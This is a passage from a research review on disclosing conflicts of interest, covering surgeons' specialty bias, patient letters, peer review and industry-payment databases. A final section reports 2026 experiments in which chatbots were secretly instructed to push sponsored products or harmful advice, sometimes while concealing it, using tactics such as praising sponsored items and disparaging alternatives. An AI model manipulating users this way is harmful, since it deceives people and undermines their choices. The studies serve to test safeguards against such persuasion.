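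### Results from other researchers

All ten experiments came from the same three researchers, and no other group appears to have repeated either the die-roll or the ferry experiment.

The closest independent study, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013), found that recipients mistrusted advice equally often with and without disclosure, and that advisors gave deceptive advice equally often. This conflicts with the drop in trust that the die-roll recipients reported. But the study used a different design and set out to examine truthfulness and trust, so it provides little evidence about whether people give in to advice they already distrust.

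### Values instead of payments

Both kinds of pressure depend on the advisor and the setting:

- The advisor has something to lose if the recipient refuses. For the panhandler effect this is a gain that depends on her choice, and for insinuation anxiety it is his good opinion of himself, or his belief that she trusts him.
- Both of them know about the disclosed interest, and each knows that the other knows.
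- He watches her choose or finds out later, or she has a relationship with him that she wants to protect.

Suppose that a client asks her accountant how much to give to charity. He tells her that he thinks people should give a lot of weight to the needs of strangers, and recommends 8 percent of her income. He earns nothing from her donation, so the panhandler effect should largely disappear. It might return if he raised money in his spare time for the charity she would give to.

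Insinuation anxiety should also weaken. A client who rejects advice from an advisor on commission hints that he is biased or corrupt, but a client who rejects the accountant's advice hints only that she disagrees with him. By stating his view, he has also given her a polite reason to disagree. She may instead worry about looking selfish or seeming to criticise his morals, but none of the ten experiments measured that worry. Even their "non-financial" interest, the doctor's publication, was a personal gain for him.

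The other two conditions still apply, because they depend on how the disclosure reaches the client and who sees her decision. If stating a value does create pressure, these conditions should reduce it. For example, the accountant's firm could describe its approach in a letter, and the client could choose a figure at home.

The closest evidence on disclosing a leaning suggests that disclosure can make people more likely to choose what the adviser favours. Surgeons sometimes tell patients with early prostate cancer that their specialty biases them towards surgery. Sah (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, analysed recordings of consultations and found that 71 percent of patients whose surgeon had admitted this bias went on to have surgery, compared with 26 percent of the others. Surgeons may have been more willing to admit the bias to patients who were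 already likely to choose surgery. But in a randomised experiment, in which men watched a video of an actor playing the surgeon, the admission still raised the share choosing surgery from 65 to 74 percent.

The men who heard the admission trusted the surgeon's expertise more, and this explained their choices better than pressure did. A surgeon's leaning is only partly a value, because it comes from his training as well as from any view about which side effects matter most. But the accountant's client might react similarly and take his strong views on charity as a sign that he knows how much she should give.

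## Disclosure in clinics, journals and markets

A surgeon's bias towards surgery resembles a value choice more than a commission does. It comes largely from training and belief, so a hospital cannot remove it by changing how it pays its surgeons. The surgeons studied by Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) worked in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays doctors salaries instead of a fee for each operation, and no rule required them to mention their bias. Their consultations therefore come closer than any experiment on commissions to showing what happens when advisors volunteer a bias they cannot give up.

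### Surgeons who admit a bias

Men with slow-growing prostate cancer can usually choose between surgery, radiation and active surveillance (monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses). Surgery and radiation lead to similar survival rates, but specialists tend to favor the one they provide. University of Utah Health's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016), a press release about the study, mentions a survey in which 79 percent of male surgeons would have chosen surgery for themselves and 92 percent of radiation oncologists would have chosen radiation. In another survey, *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life among radiation oncologists* (2014), both groups thought their own treatment was more effective and better for patients' quality of life. These doctors seem to believe their own advice, and Cain and Banker thought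 the laboratory experiments had missed this kind of sincere bias.

Fagerlin recorded the conversations in which 219 men at four hospitals discussed their diagnosis with a surgeon. In 35 of them, the surgeon acknowledged a bias, with remarks such as "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased toward surgery". Six months later, 25 of these 35 men had chosen surgery, compared with 47 of the other 184.

The surgeons who admitted a bias also recommended surgery more strongly. Sah suggested in a newspaper article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Paradox of Disclosure* (2016), that they may have been trying to overcome the discounting they expected from their patients, which would be strategic exaggeration. However, Sah and colleagues found that surgeons also gave stronger recommendations when they discussed seeing a doctor from another specialty. Moral licensing could explain both results, since a surgeon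 who has offered the patient a safeguard may feel freer to press his own view. The strong opinion may also have come first, and surgeons who were about to argue hard for an operation may have thought it fair to admit their bias.

### What the recordings cannot show

The men had stated their treatment preferences before the consultation, and these did not differ significantly between those who heard an admission of bias and those who did not. This is evidence against the possibility that surgeons admitted their bias mostly to men who already wanted surgery. The difference in treatment also remained significant after adjusting for demographics, the stage of the cancer and how far each man wanted to share in the decision. A medical news report reposted as health-1newsworld's *Disclosure of Specialty Bias Shown to Impact Treatment Outcomes* (2016) says that men who heard an admission were 2.07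 times as likely to choose surgery, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.47 to 2.92. The raw figures give a ratio of about 2.8, so 2.07 is presumably the adjusted ratio.

These checks leave several explanations open. The smaller group had only 35 men, so the checks could have missed a moderate difference between the groups' earlier preferences. Surgeons also learn things during a visit that questionnaires don't record. A surgeon might judge a fit 58-year-old man to be a good candidate, recommend the operation warmly and mention his own bias because the conversation was already heading towards surgery. A few persuasive surgeons might also have made most of the disclosures.

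The size of the difference also depends on what counts as an admission. In an earlier analysis of 243 recordings, the researchers counted 58 admissions. Of the patients who heard one, 43 percent chose surgery, compared with 27 percent of the others. That gap of 16 percentage points is about a third of the gap in the later analysis.

Sah and her colleagues therefore ran a randomised experiment with 447 men who had never had prostate cancer. Each man imagined being a patient and watched video clips in which an actor playing a surgeon gave the diagnosis and described surgery and radiation. One group also saw a clip in which the surgeon referred to his bias and said, "Remember, I am a surgeon, so I know more about surgery than radiation." The researchers took the wording from one of the real consultations.

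| | No admission | Admission |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the surgeon was likely to be biased | 40% | 66% |
| Trust in the surgeon (out of 7) | 5.44 | 5.65 |
| Chose surgery | 65% | 74% |

When the surgeon admitted his bias, many more of the men thought he was biased, but they chose the treatment he favored more often and trusted him slightly more. Their most useful precaution was to see a radiation oncologist before deciding, and the admission did not make them significantly more likely to say they would.

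The difference in choices was much smaller in the experiment than in the hospitals. Odds are better than percentage points for this comparison because far more men in the experiment chose surgery even without an admission. In the hospitals, the odds of surgery were 25 to 10 after an admission and 47 to 137 without one, a ratio of about seven. In the experiment, the ratio was only about one and a half. The experiment kept the surgeon's recommendation the same for both groups, so the larger hospital ratio probably reflects the stronger recommendations, unmeasured differences between patients, or both. The comparison is loose because the experiment offered two treatments instead of three and nobody in it had cancer.

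The clip's wording also makes the result harder to interpret, because "I know more about surgery than radiation" is both a warning about bias and a claim to expertise in surgery. Men may have responded to the claim and paid little attention to the warning, as readers of sponsored blogs seem to have done. The experiment did not test a statement that admits the same bias without claiming skill, such as "I tend to recommend surgery even when radiation would suit the patient equally well."

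A sentence meant to make patients more cautious about surgery had the opposite effect on average. The extra 9 points don't show that men chose badly, because the treatments have different side effects and a man who particularly wants the tumour out may be right to choose surgery. In a 2016 interview, *Patients More Likely to Trust Physicians Who Disclose Bias*, Sah suggested that future studies should test second opinions, disclosure by someone other than the doctor, and alternatives to disclosing the bias.

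### Letters to patients

Two large randomised trials tested financial disclosures on real patients. Both used letters, so the doctor did not have to say anything.

*A Trial of Disclosing Physicians' Financial Incentives to Patients* (Steven Pearson and colleagues, 2006) covered 8,000 adults at two large medical practices, one near Boston and one near Los Angeles. Some patients, chosen at random, received a letter from their practice's chief medical officer explaining how the practice paid its primary care doctors. The researchers surveyed the patients about three months later.

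Patients who had received the letter were better at identifying how their doctor was paid, but they trusted him no more or less than other patients did. In Boston they were slightly more loyal to the practice (73 versus 70 percent). Among patients who remembered the letter, more than a fifth said it had increased their trust and fewer than one in twenty said it had reduced it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that patients may see disclosure as a sign of honesty, or payments as a sign of professional standing. The overall comparison, which showed no change in trust, is more reliable than these recollections because people who remember a letter about doctors' pay may be unusual.

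The trial by Rose and colleagues (2021) concerned a conflict of interest closer to those in the experiments. It involved 1,903 patients at the outpatient clinics of a large American academic hospital in 2015 and 2016, all with appointments to see doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. The researchers randomly assigned patients to receive the hospital's usual appointment reminder or one that also disclosed the doctor's payments. Some versions of the disclosure also explained the risks of such payments, their benefits, or both.

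Patients who received a disclosure missed or cancelled no more appointments than patients who did not. Of the 1,276 patients the researchers approached after an eligible visit, 867 completed a survey. Disclosure improved their knowledge of their doctor's financial ties but did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or the hospital. Explaining the risks or the benefits made no difference either. Only 6 percent of the patients who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of their doctor.

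The trial surveyed 867 people, which should usually be enough to detect a difference in trust of about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the imagined consultation about a clinical trial, disclosing a referral fee lowered trust by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and in the die-roll experiment trust fell by about half a point. If individual answers vary by roughly one point, as they often do on such scales, Rose and colleagues would probably have detected a fall of either size. Sah, who helped run the experiments that found those falls, also co-authored the hospital trial, so it is hard to attribute the null result to researchers who wanted to find no effect.

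It is less clear that the patients were wrong. The letter told them that their doctor had earned money from industry, but that money may have had little to do with why they were there. A cardiologist who advises a maker of heart valves has no obvious conflict of interest when she treats high blood pressure with a cheap generic drug. In most laboratory experiments, by contrast, the advisor earned more from the option he recommended. The researchers measured attendance and trust but not whether patients accepted a particular treatment, so patients could have trusted their doctor as much as before and still asked more questions about a new prescription.

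### Peer reviewers and other doctors

Patients may lack the knowledge to use a disclosure. Doctors who read medical research should be better at it, and many say they would discount a study with a conflict of interest. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, tested this with summaries of clinical trials of made-up drugs. They varied how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. Doctors rated the rigorous trials more highly. But when they read that a drug company had funded a trial, they thought less of its methods and were less willing to believe or act on its results, however rigorous the trial was.

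This reaction is reasonable when a trial is weak. But if a company funds a large, careful study of a drug that works, doctors who discount its results may leave patients on a worse treatment. Similarly, in the survey of trust in economics papers, readers responded much more to the presence of a payment than to its size.

By contrast, disclosure made little difference to the average rating peer reviewers gave manuscripts in a real setting. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, a 2019 *BMJ* trial by Leslie John and colleagues, randomly assigned 838 reviewers for the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* either to see authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations before reviewing or not to see them. The reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts over several years, and their average quality rating was about 2.7 out of 5 in both groups.

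The reviewers may have had a good reason for ignoring the declarations. They could judge the methods directly from the full manuscript, whereas Kesselheim's doctors had only a short summary and had to use the funding as a clue to what it left out. But manuscripts rarely reveal which analyses their authors tried and abandoned, and a conflict of interest should make reviewers more worried about those. The trial does not show whether the reviewers considered this and found no cause for concern, or barely looked at the declarations.

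Research on journals' disclosure policies mostly measures whether journals have them. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 studies of policies on drug and device research published since 2009. In a typical survey of journals, 97 percent had a policy on authors' conflicts, but only 32 percent had one for editors, who decide what to publish. Sixteen studies assessed what a policy had achieved, and only three of those were controlled experiments. The review concludes that disclosure policies are not particularly effective at reducing the risk of bias, and that journals do not design or enforce them consistently. Because there are so few experiments, the evidence that journals' policies fail is much weaker than the evidence that they are widespread.

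### Working on the discloser

Disclosure might be worth having even if no recipient ever used it well. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil made this case in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book on public disclosure in fields from car safety to restaurant hygiene. In their account, an organisation publishes information about itself, some of the people who use it change what they buy or whom they trust, and the organisation changes its conduct to win them back. An organisation that foresees this reaction may improve before anyone has responded. Loewenstein and colleagues, summarising the research, say that when public disclosure has good effects, these usually come from the people the information is about rather than the people who receive it.

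The prospect of disclosure can change the behavior of those who must disclose. This helps explain why car makers redesigned vehicles that tended to roll over, and why restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner. Loewenstein and colleagues expected the same prospect to discourage doctors from entering relationships with industry that are hard to justify. In experiments, most advisors who could refuse a conflict did so when they would have to disclose it.

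A 2010 US law made drug and device companies report their payments to doctors, including gifts worth as little as about $10, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021), Guo, Sriram and Manchanda found that disclosure reduced monthly payments by 2 percent on average, though payments rose significantly for 14 percent of doctor-drug pairs. The decline was smaller for the most heavily marketed drugs and for the doctors who had received the most money.

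A 2 percent fall would reduce a doctor's payments from $20,000 a year to $19,600. If disclosure had worked as it did with restaurant hygiene, the largest payments should have fallen most, since they are the hardest to justify in public.

Studies of earlier state disclosure laws found mixed effects on prescribing. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found little or no effect in Maine and West Virginia, while Guo, Sriram and Manchanda found that prescriptions for three classes of drugs fell after Massachusetts adopted its law. Both studies compare states that differ in other ways, so neither is as strong as a randomised trial. The Massachusetts result is a reason to think that doctors sometimes react to disclosure even if companies keep paying them.

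Open Payments may have had a small effect because hardly any patients look at it. When participants in one experiment tried to find their own doctor on a website that the news organisation ProPublica had built from such records, only 8 percent succeeded. Diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade in the window as they decide whether to go in, but a patient would have to know that the database exists, search for it and work out what a payment for "consulting" means, perhaps while ill. Loewenstein and colleagues proposed that consumer watchdog groups help patients interpret the records, which would restore some of the pressure on doctors.

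A poor hygiene grade is direct evidence of a dirty kitchen, and the owner can improve it by cleaning, whereas a payment to a doctor is only a reason to suspect biased advice. A doctor who is certain that a $5,000 speaking fee has never affected her prescriptions will see nothing to correct, and her colleagues may have accepted similar fees. She could refuse the next fee, but the database would not show whether her prescribing had been biased or had improved.

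The argument does not apply to the surgeons' bias, because a surgeon cannot give up his specialty to avoid disclosing it, the way a doctor can turn down a fee. He could only change his advice, for example by also sending every patient to a radiation oncologist. In the recordings, surgeons who admitted a bias argued more strongly for surgery.

Bloggers who recommend products have more reason to hide their payments than to refuse them. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson studied more than 150,000 posts from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs. Only 346, or 0.2 percent, disclosed a conflict of interest, although companies often approach influential bloggers about their products. Readers' comments were more positive under the posts with a disclosure, but bloggers may have disclosed only the sponsorships they were proudest of, so this is weak evidence that disclosure made the comments more positive. Fung,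 Graham and Weil would expect disclosure to work by giving bloggers a reason to turn sponsors down, but it gives them little reason to do so if it does not put readers off.

Loewenstein and his co-authors also worried that doctors as a profession might come to think that declaring their conflicts deals with them, and lose interest in reforms that would remove the conflicts. They gave the example of fees for each procedure, which influence American medicine more than drug companies' gifts do but do not appear in a database of industry payments. This would be moral licensing on a much larger scale than in the coin-jar experiment, but it is so far a conjecture.

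### Why the effects shrink

The field studies support the laboratory finding that people who learn about a bias do little to correct for it. Patients who received disclosure letters knew more about their doctors' income but trusted them as much as before, and men who heard a surgeon admit his bias chose surgery more often. Those surgeons also gave stronger recommendations, which fits the laboratory finding that advisors exaggerate after disclosing, but this evidence is only correlational.

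Disclosure regularly lowered trust in the experiments but not in the hospitals. This is probably partly because a disclosure is more noticeable in an experiment. A participant reads a few sentences, one of which is about a conflict of interest, and then answers questions about trust. A patient reads an appointment letter, and by the time anyone asks her about trust she has met the doctor, who may have listened well and relieved her pain. Patients also have more to lose by becoming suspicious than participants rating an imaginary doctor, because a patient who stops trusting her doctor has to find another and wait for an appointment.

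The trials provide much less evidence about pressure to follow advice. A letter from the hospital comes from a third party, which was one of the changes that reduced compliance in the die-roll experiments. Insinuation anxiety might be strongest when a doctor mentions a referral fee while handing the patient a consent form. Neither Pearson's trial nor the one by Rose and colleagues included in-person disclosure or recorded which treatments patients later accepted.

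## Experiments in which an AI's stake or slant is disclosed

In the hospital trials, patients received a letter about a doctor's income before the doctor had given any advice. An AI system can show a disclosure right next to its advice, and researchers can randomly assign the system a stake or a slant, which they cannot do with a surgeon. Several teams did so in 2026. Because their participants took advice from AI, applying the results to AI users requires less extrapolation than applying results from studies of doctors and brokers. Most of the experiments, though, concern commercial stakes or deliberate persuasion, not the values behind an answer.

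### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly designated as sponsored a fifth of the books it displayed. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books suited a reader's request about as well as the others.

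Some participants used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Three other versions had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books. One of these came with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label beside it. Another had instructions to hide what it was doing.

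Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
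| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A random pick would have been a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Listing the sponsored books first raised that rate only slightly, but persuasion tripled it. The five models did not differ significantly.

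The warning and labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The researchers had predicted a significant drop, but this one was not significant (p = 0.47). Going by the reported standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also weaker than one within a single study, because the two groups took part in separate studies about three weeks apart. Labels may help somewhat, but even a fall of 12 points would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

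### What the label left out

Participants who saw the labels were about twice as good at detecting the bias, but the labels did little to change their choices. Salvi and his co-authors suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to how the chatbot was talking.

The transcripts make this plausible. The chatbot praised the sponsored books and used 67 more words on average to describe them than other books. It described the other books flatly and added caveats. Conversations in which it disparaged the alternatives more were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, though the researchers did not vary the tactics at random. A label on a sponsored book doesn't warn the reader that a lukewarm description of another book is part of the same sales pitch. Occasionally the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, much as readers of fashion blogs seem to have interpreted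 it.

It is less clear that participants made a mistake here than in the coin-jar experiment, where recipients who followed inflated advice lost money. A sponsored book was as likely to be a good read as any other. Participants could also swap their book for $1 in cash, and the share who kept the book, between 30 and 39 percent, did not differ significantly between conditions.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the group that had seen the labels all along. If the labels had already given those participants all the relevant information, the explanation should have changed fewer of their minds.

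The chatbot in this experiment had a commercial stake and explicit instructions to persuade. An assistant that recommends giving 8 percent to charity may have neither, so the 61.2 percent figure doesn't show how strongly an assistant's ordinary value choices influence people. The label's weak effect may apply more readily to value disclaimers, because a disclaimer would also appear beside one part of an answer while the value weighting shaped the rest. This is an inference, and a sentence about values could prompt more thought than the word "Sponsored".

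People do react to such labels when asked about them. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people compare AI answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When the advertisement was marked "Sponsored", their preferences shifted towards having it at the end. But they were rating layouts rather than choosing products.

### Naming the tactic

A more detailed disclosure had a much larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For 238 of them, a notice interrupted the chat after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure it used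 (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed how the tactic might work on the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the chatbot tried to raise their rating. The rating rose by 15.3 points among those who saw no disclosures and by 3.3 points, or 78 percent less, among those who did. Participants who saw disclosures also had less trust that the chatbot had good intentions (3.51 versus 5.02 out of 7) and less intention to act on its advice. Participants' confidence in their own beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

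Smith and her colleagues did not compare the full interface with a simple label, so it is unclear which part of it worked. The interface differed from the label on the books in at least two useful ways. It pointed out the persuasion phrase by phrase, and it described the aim as harmful, which gave participants a clear reason to reject the advice. A third difference is that the chatbot had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. Anyone whom a tag prompted to object would then have faced less pressure, which exaggerates what the disclosures could do elsewhere.

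The tags were also accurate because the chatbot planned each tactic before it wrote a reply and the interface took the tags from that plan, which would not happen outside the experiment. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. Value choices would be even harder to tag, because an assistant trained to care about strangers has no written plan that records whether this training moved its answer from 7 percent to 8.

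### Warnings before the conversation

A short warning can be written without access to the model's plans. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each participant discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may stress one side of an issue.

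Participants who read no warning moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 59) but did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

In one of the experiments, the warning also told some participants which way the chatbot would argue. This specific warning reduced the change in attitude by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The unpublished anchoring study by Cain and Moore had a similar result with human sources. In the AI case, this may be because a chatbot that argues openly reveals its direction in its first reply. But when an assistant answers "8 percent", the user can't tell whether that is high or low for someone with her values.

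Warnings about error seem to have less effect than warnings about motive. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice false statements from AI systems and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they cite, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Information about where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, but the evidence was limited.

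Longer warnings can lower people's trust in AI without making them more certain about when to rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people scripted conversations in which an AI answered health questions. A comparison group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. Everyone else first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer. Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among those who read the cards and 3.13 in the comparison group. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general.

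Zhou and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in deciding when to use AI for health questions. They expected the cards to raise this confidence, but it was slightly lower among people who read them (3.85 versus 3.97), a difference that could be due to chance. However, among people who knew more about AI, those who read the cards were more confident than those in the comparison group.

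This outcome is only a self-rating. In the comparison group, the people who understood language models least were the most confident about when to rely on them, so some of them probably should have been less confident. The experiment therefore does not show whether the cards improved anyone's decisions. It does show that trust is easy to lower, which is one reason not to count lower trust alone as a success.

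### Disclosing a political leaning

Political slant is closer than sponsorship to a value choice. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation about one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful. Beforehand, the researchers randomly gave participants one of four introductions:

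- a blank screen;
- a note that AI models have biases, in no particular direction, which their developers try to correct;
- a warning that the data used to train ChatGPT leaned towards sources on the side of the party the participant opposed;
- the same warning with details of the possible political ties of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the shorter warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning cut persuasion by 28 percent relative to the blank screen (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). Among participants who saw the blank screen, 34 percent abandoned the belief, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the longer warning.

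Both warnings also reduced persuasion significantly more than the note about bias in no particular direction. The direction of the bias mattered here, unlike in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, perhaps because the warnings told people not only which answer the chatbot would defend but also that it was on the other side.

ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most economists hold, so by that standard the warnings left people worse informed. Sah and Feiler found the same kind of loss when recipients turned down a better lottery because the advisor had disclosed a bonus. But the transcripts show that participants who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, rather than simply dismissing it. This made them harder to correct on a question of fact, but when the question is how much to give to charity, arguing with the assistant could help a user find out what she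 thinks.

People who notice an AI's slant may still be swayed by it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites work by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions and allocation of funds in the direction of the bias, even when their earlier views ran the other way. Recognising the bias did little to prevent this. According to the same paper, prior knowledge of AI can make people somewhat less susceptible. Recognising a bias differs from learning about it in a disclosure, because people who spot one on their own may be unusual in other ways.

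The warnings used by DiGiuseppe and Robison are the closest to a value disclaimer in these experiments. But they came from the researchers rather than the assistant, and they described the model as favouring an opposing party, whereas a disclaimer would describe how the answer weighs two things that most users care about. The conversation was also about economic claims on which experts largely agree. A search found no randomised test of a value disclaimer itself.

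### An experiment with the 8 percent answer

Researchers could use the charity question for the test. A week before using the assistant, participants would answer questions about trade-offs, such as how many times more good $1,000 would have to do for strangers than for their own family before they would give it away. Someone who answers ten values a benefit to a stranger at a tenth of the same benefit to her family.

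The researchers would then need facts that turn these weights into a share of income. Suppose that, for a household earning $50,000, the first $1,000 given away does 60 times as much good for strangers as it would have done at home, the second 40 times, the third 20, the fourth 12 and the fifth 8. A participant who counts a stranger's good a tenth as much as her family's should give $4,000, or 8 percent, because the fifth $1,000 would be worth only 0.8 of what her family loses. A participant who counts it a fiftieth as much should give $1,000, or 2 percent. The figures are invented, but everyone in the experiment would receive the same ones.

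The assistant would recommend 8 percent to half of the participants and 2 percent to the other half, at random and with the same reasons. Both recommendations are honest, since each follows from a weighting that some people hold. Within each half, participants would see one of four versions of the answer:

- no disclaimer;
- a boilerplate sentence that the answer reflects certain values;
- a sentence naming the two things the answer weighs, strangers and family;
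- a sentence stating the weight the answer uses and the share that would follow from the other weight.

Participants would then choose a share to donate. To make the choice cost them real money, the researchers could enter everyone in a draw for $500 and send the winner's chosen share of the prize to a charity.

As with the mock jurors, the gap between the two groups would show how far the recommendation itself moved people. But a smaller gap alone would not show that a disclaimer had helped. Suppose the assistant recommends 8 percent to two people, one whose own weights imply 8 and one whose own weights imply 2. The table gives invented results, in percent of income.

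| | Gift from the person whose weights imply 8 | Gift from the person whose weights imply 2 | Average gift | Average distance from own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Disclaimer that only lowers trust | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Disclaimer that informs | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Both disclaimers reduce the average gift by a similar amount. But the one that only lowers trust leaves people, on average, exactly as far from their own values as before, because it helps one person as much as it harms the other. Only the last column distinguishes the two disclaimers, so the researchers need the trade-off answers as well as the random recommendations.

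Such a test would have to be large. Suppose the chosen shares have a standard deviation of 4 points, and a disclaimer halves the gap between the two groups from 2 points to 1. The researchers would need about 500 people per group under each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Comparing one disclaimer with none would therefore take about 2,000 people, roughly as many as chose books, and testing all four versions would take about 4,000.

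The design's main weakness is the trade-off questions. Many people have no settled view about how much a stranger's good should count, and their answers might change within a week. Asking some participants twice before the conversation would show how stable the answers are. If the answers changed as much between those two sittings as they did after talking to the assistant, the distance from a person's "own weights" would mean little.

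### Learning which assistant to distrust

Users might not need a disclaimer if experience taught them which assistants to discount. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether it does. Students answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, all with a correct answer, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The main version had 420 students, about half of whom had real conversations while the others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the assistant argued either for the correct answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

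Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad assistant. Students who did not see them followed the bad assistant at least as often as the good one, and the 10-point difference could be due to chance. An earlier version of the experiment, which gave no feedback and used questions the students were unsure about, had much the same result. On the last question, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 89 percent of the students and the always-right one persuaded 90 percent. Those students rated the always-wrong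 assistant as mistaken more often, but this did not affect what they did.

Jones and colleagues point out that people may never get such feedback on political or interpersonal matters. How much to give to charity is a similar question. A user who gives 8 percent will find out whether she can still pay the rent, but she will never find out whether she gave strangers' interests the right weight. If people fail to notice that an assistant is wrong about physics four times out of four, they are unlikely to notice by themselves that one gives slightly more weight to strangers than they do. This is an inference from facts to values, and it could be wrong. People may know their own values better than they know physics, so they might notice an answer that conflicts with those values.

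The 67 percent figure is also a warning, because students who had seen the assistant be right four times were the most likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong. An assistant that is reliable on rent, tax and charity ratings might similarly earn trust that users extend to how it weighs the interests of strangers against those of family, where its record on facts is irrelevant. The experiment did not test this, because all its questions were factual.

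Something like feedback is possible for values if it concerns agreement with the user's own values instead of truth. In the charity experiment, the assistant could show a participant the share it recommended next to the share her own trade-off answers imply. After several such comparisons, she might learn how much more this assistant usually suggests than she would want to give.

### Saying no to a chatbot

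When human advisors disclosed a commission, the panhandler effect and insinuation anxiety made their advice harder to refuse. With the AI systems, by contrast, the labels on the books, the tags on manipulative replies and the warnings about persuasion or party bias left people less influenced than before or about as influenced.

Like one of the die-roll experiments, the book experiment gave participants a private chance to reconsider. They could give up their book for $1 without the chatbot knowing. Those who had picked under persuasion kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had interested people in the books rather than just worn them down. This is a weaker test than the die-roll one because participants could only give up the book for cash, not switch to another.

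Users in the experiment on manipulative tactics seem to have felt free to refuse. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people who had seen the disclosures. Users argued with the substance of the advice in 28 percent of the messages and flatly declined something in 7 percent. A few insulted the chatbot. But they accused it of having an agenda in only about 5 percent, even though they had just been told that it had one. They may have held back for fear of giving offence, or because they saw no point in confronting a program.

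None of these experiments reproduced the conditions that made the pressure strong between people. The disclosures came mainly from the interface rather than the chatbot itself, much like the third-party notes that weakened the effect in the die-roll experiments. The chatbot also had no prize of its own to lose. Users might feel more pressure if an assistant itself said that a purchase would help keep its service free, or if they had talked to it every day for a year.

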